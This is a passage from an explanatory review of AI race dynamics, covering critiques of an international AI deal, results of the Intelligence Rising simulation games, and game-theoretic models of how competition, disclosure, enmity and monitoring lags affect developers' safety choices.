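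A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan covers punishment in detail but says little about how to settle disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until they reach an agreement. The critic asks whether governments are supposed to sign up for "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A country that relied less on AI chips might gain by destroying everyone's. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but the only sign of a dangerous AI project might be the opinion of experts who often disagree.

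A member of the Plan A team replied by inviting the critic to propose a better procedure and argued that even a loose deal would be better than none. That is probably true of a deal that holds, but the critic's point was that governments may refuse to sign a deal without a procedure.

China may also see no need for a deal. The critic estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind American ones, but noted that China leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots and may not believe it is about to lose. The team conceded that this would weaken its case that China would be interested, but said the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China were catching up. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would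 also slow China's. If that is right, the United States would lose less by moving first than the prisoner's dilemma suggests.

The plan puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo would expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, though he considers every alternative worse.

### What players did in simulation games

People have acted out some of these scenarios, which nobody can test in an experiment. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, between September 2020 and July 2024, and described them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Four teams, usually of two or three people, play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses two policy actions and divides up its research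 effort without knowing what the others are doing, and it can keep either choice secret. A facilitator then decides what happened. Research moves the teams up a four-level technology tree with transformative AI at the top, and a team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

Several teams often reached transformative AI together on the final turn of a game. No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI or were training to. In some games, the players paused earlier, before anyone could build the most advanced systems, and those games often avoided a catastrophe.

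In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader. A few games went as far as nuclear weapons. Agreements to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly were rare and fragile. When players made one, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research resources chose to cheat.

After years of this, the facilitators concluded that rival governments often need a guarantee, before anyone wins, that the winner will let the others keep their independence. Without it, the runner-up sees defeat as a threat to its existence and feels justified in attacking. But the facilitators could not say what would stop the winner from breaking its promise, which is the commitment problem that X and Y had.

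None of this shows how likely such events are in reality. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that governments usually fell behind. The game also ends at a known point, after which nobody has a reputation to protect, and this alone could explain much of the last-minute cheating and the refusal to delay. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and interpreted the results. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and they describe most patterns as happening "often" or "usually", without a count.

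The players were mostly young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans. They tended to portray China as more consistent than the United States about reducing risk, which may reflect how Westerners imagine China more than it reflects the Chinese government. The games are more useful for revealing moves that a planner might overlook, such as an attack on a front-runner whose system is perfectly safe.

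### One dominant developer or several?

Many of these problems would disappear if one developer were so far ahead that it could ignore the rest. It could take its time, and its AI would have no equal to fight. There would also be fewer chances for something to go wrong. In the game Intelligence Rising, each team that deploys transformative AI rolls separately for safety, and one failure is enough to prevent a good ending. If each system had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk would be 10% with one system and 34% with four.

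That calculation probably exaggerates the difference. Developers use similar methods, so their systems may share flaws and succeed or fail together. Karnofsky's argument for releasing safe AI also counts in favor of having several systems, because safe ones might restrain a dangerous one, while a lone system that went wrong would face no opposition.

Developers could build a single system through a joint project, so that no one developer wins. Torges favoured this approach, especially when the race is close. It would end the race between the project's members and leave their systems nothing to bargain over. Countries have built large projects together, including the particle physics laboratory CERN and the International Space Station, but mainly to share costs or expertise. Torges knew of no case in which rivals had merged their projects to solve a coordination problem.

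The main argument against a single leader is the power it would have. Kokotajlo fears that one to three companies could take over nearly all work while choosing their systems' values in secret. A slight bias in a popular chatbot could swing an election without anyone noticing, and later the same companies might command armies of robots. Good safety work does not remove this danger, as the second ending of *AI 2027* illustrates. Rivals would also have strong reason to attack a dominant developer before its lead became permanent.

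How fast AI improves may matter more than how many developers there are. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* sorts its scenarios by whether automated research brings rapid or gradual progress and whether one actor dominates or several compete. If progress is gradual, several developers have time to learn from one another's failures, and competition limits what any of them can do to the public. Rapid progress leaves them little time to learn, which strengthens the case for a single project. Plan A is an attempt to have many developers without rapid progress.

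But slowing everyone down takes a lot of government power. A critic of Plan A objects that, in an economy that runs on AI, governments could read almost everything that passes through it. By the critic's count, only 100,000 H100-equivalents of compute worldwide would go to services that reliably keep no record of what consumers ask, while a hundred billion would have no such protection. The Plan A team answered that the plan would still work if a much larger share of compute were private, and that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives. Another commenter doubted that the privacy rules would survive, because the governments and companies in charge could agree to drop them.

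## When does competition make developers cut safety?

In the Intelligence Rising games, no team delayed deployment to make its system safer. A game can't show how much that depended on the number of teams, how far apart they were in the race or what they knew about each other, because all of these vary at once. A formal model can change one of them and hold the rest fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that several later ones extend.

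*Racing to the Precipice* models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ* with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

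A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The size of *μ* determines how much ability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is enough for the least able team to catch up with the most able one if *μ* = 1, but closes only a quarter of the gap if *μ* = 4.

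### What the teams know

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this described AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *es* more to it than losing, so it gains *esε*/*μ*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is less safe by *ε*, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1.

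Now suppose each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. A more capable team can choose more safety and still win, so *s* rises with *x*, at a slope of *s*′. A rival's score rises by 1 − *s*′ for each extra unit of capability, so lowering safety by *ε* lets a team overtake rivals who are up to *ε*/(1 − *s*′) more capable. With two teams, this raises the chance of winning by *ε*/(*μ*(1 − *s*′)). The expected loss is *ε* times *x*/*μ*, the chance that the rival was less capable and the team would have won anyway. Setting the expected gain equal to this loss gives *es* = *x*(1 − *s*′), so *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*). For *n* teams, *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

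If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap *Δ* between the best two teams matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*. Winning would then be worth just under *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore prefers to overtake when *s* exceeds *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can raise its safety to that level without being overtaken. At *e* = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a lead of 1.

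Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the probability of disaster.

| Teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *μ*/(*en*) | 1 − *μ*/(*en*) if *μ* < *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − (*μ* × *n*)/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if *μ* < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ] |
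| Everybody's | *Δ*/*e* | 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if *μ* < *e*; otherwise add (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ] to that |

With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, teams that know nothing choose *s* = ½, so the risk is 50%. If they know only their own capability, the winner's safety is half its capability. The better of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages ⅔, so the winner's safety averages ⅓ and the risk is 67%. If they know everything, the winner's safety equals its lead, which also averages ⅓. At *e* = 1 the formulas give these risks:

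| Teams know | 2 teams, *μ* = 1 | 5 teams, *μ* = 1 | 2 teams, *μ* = 4 | 5 teams, *μ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 8.3% | 33% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 22.9% | 45% |

Risk falls when ability matters more. More surprisingly, knowledge never reduces risk in this table. Take two teams with *μ* = 4 and capabilities of 3 and 2.8. If each knows only its own capability, both can be completely safe, because half of each capability is above 1. If each also knows the other's, the leader realises that its rival could overtake it by dropping slightly more than a fifth of its precautions. The leader therefore keeps a safety level of only 0.2, and the race has an 80% chance of ending in disaster.

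Knowing a rival's capability can also make a team safer. A team with a capability of 1.5 that doesn't know its rival's capability chooses a safety level of 0.75. If it learns that the rival's capability is only 0.2, it can be completely safe. But when *μ* = 4, close races are more common than races between two weak teams. The gap in capability is less than 1 in 44% of races, while both teams are weak enough to take risks in only 25%. At *μ* = 10, the risk is 1.3% if teams know only their own capability and 9.7% if they know every team's.

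In every row of the table, the risk is higher with five teams than with two, but adding teams does not always raise the risk. If teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At *μ* = 10, the risk in this case is 0.5% with five teams, less than half the risk with two.

Lowering enmity reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged. It can also reverse the effect of knowledge, so that teams knowing each other's capabilities reduces the risk instead of raising it. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues suggested lowering enmity by sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They acknowledged that keeping capabilities secret can make it harder to build the trust that such agreements need.

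Companies could also share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* uses the same model to study a promise, made before anyone is clearly ahead, that the winner will share its gains. In theory, such a promise can lead every firm to choose complete safety and leave them all better off. Take the two teams with *μ* = 1 that know nothing, and suppose *e* = 1 only because losers get nothing. Each has a ½ chance of winning and, if it wins, a ½ chance of avoiding disaster, so it can expect ½ × ½ = 0.25. If the winner must give a third of its gains to the loser, the prize for winning shrinks enough that both choose complete safety, and each can expect 0.5. The promise doesn't help if a team minds its rival's victory for other reasons, as governments often do.

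### When a small lead does not settle the race

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score wins, however small its lead. A research race also involves luck, since the less able team may try the right idea first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) therefore gives the leader a probability of winning instead. If one of two states leads by *d* points, it wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is called the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, both states are equally likely to win. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches certainty, as in Armstrong's model.

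Disclosure now has two opposing effects. It reduces competition between states that learn they are far apart, but it leads states that learn they are close to cut safety to get ahead. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety helps a state little even in a close race, so the first effect is stronger. In the main simulation, with *μ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above.

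The warning against disclosure thus holds only when small leads decide the race, but *m* = 6 is not an extreme value. At *m* = 6, a state that starts from an even race and gives up a tenth of its full range of precautions raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. The switch will come at a different point for other values of *μ* and *e*. Teams that know nothing remain at least as safe as teams that know their own capability, but real developers cannot choose to forget what they know.

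Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War history. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the American air force believed its country was far behind. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure would have shown the United States that it was not behind. Sputnik had the opposite effect. It showed Americans that a rival they had underestimated was slightly ahead, and they revived a satellite programme that had been drifting.

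These cases make the mechanism more plausible, but they don't test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues give only one example for each combination of gap and secrecy, and the space race posed little danger to anyone but its participants.

Their account of the atomic bomb is more useful for AI, because it suggests how decisiveness changes over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast when it would have a bomb. Secrecy and spending increased. A race is also more decisive when the new technology is a new version of an existing one. Developers who expect to reach transformative AI by scaling up current methods may therefore believe they are in a decisive race,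 whether or not they are.

This kind of decisiveness concerns who wins, whereas Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage concerns what the winner can do afterwards. In these models, such an advantage appears as high enmity, because losing is so bad for the loser. Automated research could raise both decisiveness and enmity. If it did, telling two developers that they are level would be dangerous, but telling a distant follower that it is far behind would still help.

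### What the losers do

In Armstrong's model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers test and deploy systems throughout a race, and the company that finishes second may still release something dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues model overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's precautions. Risk rises with the loser's weight, partly because losers tend to be weaker and take more chances, and partly because each side gets less of the benefit of its own caution. For two teams that know nothing, with *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 and the highest score winning, the risk rises from 50% when only the winner's precautions count to 75% when both sides' count equally.

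The teams in Armstrong's model also move only once, so they cannot wait until they understand their technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), gives two states that option. Each state learns about a technology in steps, at random intervals, and may use it at any time. It can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or, once it has learned more, a weaker one that it understands better. A state that reaches the third and highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk.

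A close race can be safer than a race with a clear leader. When two states are level, each has a fair chance of winning later with a safe system, so each can be somewhat cautious. A state that has fallen behind may see its only chance in using the technology it has now. Whether it does so depends on how much it would hate to lose and how likely its inferior technology is to succeed. If both are high, the lagging state is the main danger, and it may provoke the leader into hurrying too. If either is low, the lagging state waits, and risk rises when it catches up.

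Some behavioural evidence suggests that people who fall behind become more reckless. In exploratory analyses in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. The state of the race explained more of their behaviour than their attitudes to risk did. But the risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people treat a danger to everyone.

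Stafford and colleagues noted that other countries might reduce the risk either by helping a laggard catch up or by helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Choosing between these opposite policies requires knowing the rivals' positions and motives. Stafford and colleagues preferred to reduce enmity, which never increases the risk in their model. They reported only the safest equilibrium in each case, but real rivals may end up in a worse one. The results can also change in models where rivals respond to each other's past choices.

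### A shared danger and a divided prize

Labs still have an incentive to hurry even if the AI industry can support several successful companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose how much of their compute to spend on making their AI more capable. In the model, a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the main commercial prize by 2.5, and labs that miss the prize still have valuable businesses.

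In the basic case, the three labs spend half of their compute on capability research and take 18 months to go from automating their engineering to building AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they could set one speed for all three, they would take 69 months, and the risk would be about 6%. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed the share of compute spent on research, and fitted the strength of the contest to match that share.

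Changing one assumption at a time is more informative. The risk falls to 49% if arriving early helps half as much, and to 12% if it doesn't help at all. The risk is 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five. Gan holds the industry's total danger at a given speed constant in these comparisons, so the increase comes entirely from labs going faster. If each additional lab brings its own danger, labs may slow down slightly as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

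In Armstrong's model, teams learn how capable their rivals are. Gan also considers a case where every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead by making a discovery, and all would slow to the speed they would have chosen together. In practice, a lab could delay publication or keep its best work private, and either would restore some of the incentive to race. Foreign rivals would also read the findings, which Gan does not model.

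*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that the race gets riskier as more firms join, because together they move a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

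Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prize is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −10 to each firm, and a rival is already racing with a 20% chance of causing one. A firm that stays out has an expected payoff of −2. If it joins, the risk of catastrophe rises to 22%, and it has an even chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −2.2 + 0.39 = −1.81. It joins, although both firms would do better if neither raced and each got zero.

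A worse catastrophe would deter the firm only if joining raised the risk. If the catastrophe is worth −100, staying out gives −20 and joining gives about −21.6, so the firm stays out. But if joining left the risk at 20%, the firm would join however bad the catastrophe was, because the expected loss would be the same either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes from these equal losses that the size of a shared disaster does not deter a race at all. That is too strong as a general rule, because it assumes that a developer cannot lower the total risk by holding back, and in Gan's model a slower lab does lower it. Still, warnings about how terrible a catastrophe would be are unlikely to restrain a developer that believes its rivals will cause one anyway.

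Limiting resources such as compute has mixed effects. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of transformative AI, but whether it also raises the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because firms put some of them into safety.

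### Can better safety methods raise the risk?

Competition can strengthen risk compensation, in which people respond to added safety by taking more risk. Drivers who wear seat belts, for example, may drive a little faster, which takes away part of the benefit. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, built an interactive model to examine whether safety breakthroughs always make AI systems safer. Modeling Cooperation, which helped build it, gives a hypothetical example in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and share it with every company. Some years later, the systems in use are as risky as before, because companies have used the extra safety to build more powerful ones.

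Adding a safety discovery to Armstrong's model can show when this happens. With two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, and with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk starts at 50%. If the discovery halves how much each precaution slows a team, the teams gain less by skipping precautions, so both choose complete safety and the risk falls to zero.

But suppose the discovery reduces the danger of every system, careful or reckless, to a fraction *β* of what it was. Dropping a precaution now adds less risk, and winning is worth more because the winner's AI is more likely to work. The same trade-off as before gives a risk of 1 − *β*/2, as long as the teams still have precautions to drop. If the discovery removes a fifth of the danger (*β* = 0.8), the risk rises to 60%. If it removes a third, the risk is 67%, and both teams have dropped all their precautions. Further improvements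 then lower the risk, but it falls below 50% only when more than half of the original danger has been removed.

Modeling Cooperation considers such an increase in total risk an edge case that is highly unlikely in practice. It requires a safety method that works equally well at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins. More commonly in their model, small safety improvements achieve little until developers reach a limit beyond which more performance is too costly. Safety improvements help most when developers are already reckless, because they have little caution left to give up.

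Stafford and colleagues found a similar pattern with sudden jumps. In one example with low enmity, both states always use their most powerful technology if the chance of disaster at each use is below about 17%. Above about 20%, both wait at first, and they use a safer version if they draw level. A discovery that reduces the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to use a technology they would otherwise have left alone, which would raise the overall risk. With higher enmity, states use the dangerous version anyway, so making it safer is more likely to help. Stafford and colleagues suggested that researchers might sometimes wait to share a partial improvement until it is large enough to lower the overall risk, or work on making a less powerful version safer.

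In Gan's model, better safety methods lower the risk, but they also lead labs to race faster, which offsets part of the benefit. A 25% increase in the productivity of safety research would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to their old speed. Instead, they raise the share of compute that they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, the faster race cancelled 26–34% of the reduction in risk. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% also helps, but the labs put all the rest into capabilities, and the risk is still 54%.

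None of this is a good reason to stop safety research. The models predict effects ranging from a large benefit to moderate harm, depending mainly on whether a discovery makes caution easier or recklessness less dangerous. Nobody has measured which effect dominates among AI companies. A speed limit would also stop developers from using a safety gain to go faster.

The calculations so far assume that developers know how dangerous their systems are. Armstrong's model shows how much the overconfidence Karnofsky warned of could raise the risk. Suppose the two teams believe that a new method has removed a fifth of the danger when it has done nothing. They drop precautions as if it had worked and think the risk is 60%. The true risk is 75%, compared with 50% without the method.

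## Can rivals hold back when nobody forces them?

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other. Real developers can watch a rival for years and slow down or speed up in response, so they might hold back without a government forcing them to. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about profit would hold back.

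### Racing and pacing

At each moment in the model, each firm chooses a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than 1. While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, nobody is in danger. Once that firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold.

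A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns exp(*αA* − *βB*) per unit of time. Its own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate *β*. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both earn more if they advance at the same pace.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1. If both pace, advancing exactly as fast as the threshold, there is no danger, but each firm's growth rate falls by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 0.5. If only one firm slows down, its growth rate falls by (1 − *g*)*α* = 1, because its rival's progress still reduces its profit at the full rate.

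The outcome depends on how these two costs compare with the danger. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger by the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the true risk. At a constant rate of 0.9, two racing firms have a 41% chance of getting through one unit of time without a disaster.

| Effective hazard | With the example's numbers | What is stable |
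|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1.0 | Only pacing |

When the danger is low, pacing fails because neither firm wants it. Two firms that are level at the threshold would both rather race, and either can guarantee itself at least the value of mutual racing by racing forever, whatever its rival does. This is the deadlock described at the start, and neither firm would consider it a failure. But if they race forever, disaster is eventually certain, and the only harm included in the model is the firms' own lost profit. Both firms could therefore find a hazard of 0.4 acceptable even if it appalled everyone else.

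Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. Take an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, and suppose one firm is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it races at once, its future profits are worth 0.3448 for each unit of profit it earns now. If it slows to the speed of the threshold but its rival keeps racing even after catching up, it has to race again and gets only 0.3396. Racing is therefore the best reply to a rival that will never slow down. But if the rival also slows to the threshold's speed once it has caught up, the leader gets about 0.370 by the same formulas. By slowing down, the leader risks losing 0.005 to gain 0.025, which is worthwhile if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the rival will slow down too.

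Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never stops racing, because the leader controls the risk for as long as it stays ahead. Constant racing by both firms is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

Faster safety progress favours pacing because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.45 whenever the leader is above the threshold. At *g* = 0.5, only racing is stable. At *g* = 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and pacing becomes possible. At *g* = 0.8, they are 0.2 and 0.4, and only pacing is stable. Safety research that makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold favours racing instead. If it lowered the hazard from 0.6 to 0.4 with *g* still at 0.5, two firms that had been able to pace would race. This is another form of the risk compensation in the earlier models.

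Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy also requires the leader to give up its whole lead, because it must wait while the follower races until the two are level. Firms already above the threshold may not stop at all. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, two level firms above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. Otherwise, both prefer to carry on and accept the risk.

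### When rivals cannot see the newest model

The model so far assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag, *L*, during which a new model earns nothing, poses no danger and is invisible to the rival. A firm that has promised to pace can then secretly switch to full speed. By the time the rival can see this, the cheating firm has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which it keeps even if the rival starts racing at once.

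In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4 and cheating without any lag is worth 0.345. As the lag grows, the value of cheating rises towards 0.417, and it passes 0.4 when *L* is about 0.61. Their formula gives these limits for other hazards:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
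| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. If the danger is below 0.5, even perfect openness would not help, and if it is 1.0 or above, the firms will pace whether or not they can see each other.

An example with invented numbers gives a rough idea of these times in months. In a market where nearly everything one firm gains comes from the other (*α* = 2 and *β* = 1.95 per year), with a discount rate of 10% a year and *g* = ½, pacing survives a lag of up to nine months if the hazard is 10% a year, but less than four months if it is 5%. This suggests that a two-month lag, which METR's inspection of internal models could not rule out, would not necessarily end restraint by itself. Automated research could change that, because firms could then make much more hidden progress in two months.

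Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal progress before deployment. They suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company and track what its unreleased models can do. In Armstrong's model, teams became more reckless when they knew their rivals' capabilities, but those teams had no chance to respond to each other. Under Fudenberg and Koh's proposal, a company that cheats can expect a quick response, so it has less to gain from cheating. Revealing that a race is close probably still carries some of the danger that Emery-Xu and colleagues found. An evaluator might avoid part of that problem by reporting only whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace, and not how good its models were.

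### Who stops first?

A firm that slows down in this model can speed up again, whereas *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), examines firms that can only stop permanently. That paper opens with the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic saying they would slow down if every rival did. In its model, the danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped.

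If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past the point where it would gain nothing by continuing even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. Competition may still lead them to go further than a single firm would alone.

When a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, each firm would rather stop second, because it can add to its lead until it finds out. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. In one example, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time.

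Matters get worse if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If the average delay is more than 2.3 units of time, two rational firms can still agree to stop at the same moment, but they might also race forever. If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is below 0.56, a firm can gain by stopping first, and two rational firms are less likely to race forever.

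Better monitoring does harm in the middle range because a firm then loses less by waiting. It can carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither stops. Stopping first is worthwhile only when the rival will learn of it very quickly, since a rational rival will then follow almost at once. This is a reason to be wary of half-measures in monitoring, but the result depends on stopping being permanent and on each firm having serious doubts about its rival. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where neither condition applies, a shorter monitoring lag never makes pacing harder. Most real pauses are reversible, so this later model is probably the better guide to an agreement between AI companies.

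*Racing to Ruin* also qualifies the idea that greater danger makes firms more careful. If a technology remains dangerous after development stops, a firm bears the existing risk whether or not it stops, so only the additional risk from going further gives it a reason to stop. In that case, raising the danger equally at every level of technology prolongs the race, because firms that expect to lose everything anyway have less future profit to protect.

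### What makes cooperation more likely

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, lists five things that make a company more likely to develop AI responsibly when its rivals might not. One is trust, meaning confidence that the others will do the same. The other four concern the payoffs, and the stag hunt at the start of this account can illustrate them. In that game, a developer needed to think its rival was more than 50% likely to be careful before it would be careful too. Each change below lowers that threshold to one third.

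| Condition | What it means | Change in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Mutual care is worth more | 3 becomes 4 |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | 0 becomes ½ |
| Low advantage | Going fast alone gains less | 2 becomes 1 |
| Shared downside | Mutual haste is worse | 1 becomes ½ |

With these numbers, adding a point of protection for a developer that holds back while others don't is twice as effective as adding a point to the reward for mutual care. A customer or government could provide that kind of protection by promising to keep buying from a company that had slowed down for safety.

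Trust and payoffs also affect each other. A developer that sees its rival's incentives improve has more reason to trust it, and one that shows more trust is likely to get more in return. Trust can also fall in the same way, when a rival's incentives worsen or one developer shows less trust. But trust is not enough in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and it makes things worse in chicken.

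Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from being early, don't compete by abandoning safety. They think the likeliest explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive. Voluntary schemes seem to benefit from similar pressure, and companies that hold back voluntarily may often do so because someone could force them to. American nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which observers generally rate as more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. One possible reason is that a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose sanctions.

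### Paying a rival in discoveries

A leader could also give its rival a reason not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a bargain in which a leading state shares some of its technology and the laggard gives up the pursuit of transformative AI. Both states can do research, which produces useful discoveries but sometimes causes accidents that hurt them both. Each discovery has a small chance of leading to transformative AI, after which the loser is permanently worse off.

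Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between the two states stays the same. The laggard gets tested technology for free, the leader no longer has to fear losing, and there are fewer accidents. If either state breaks the deal, both start racing. Cash payments are less reliable. If the leader paid the laggard to stay out of the race but shared no technology, the gap would widen until the laggard was no longer a threat and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing earlier, and in some cases the deal would never begin.

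Whether the bargain works depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one example, it must be exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is only one ahead, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader feels safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself. Higher stakes can help. When Stafford and Trager lower the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the bargain fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share discoveries to avoid one. The bargain looks better suited to a leader and a more distant follower than to the leading American companies, which are very close together.

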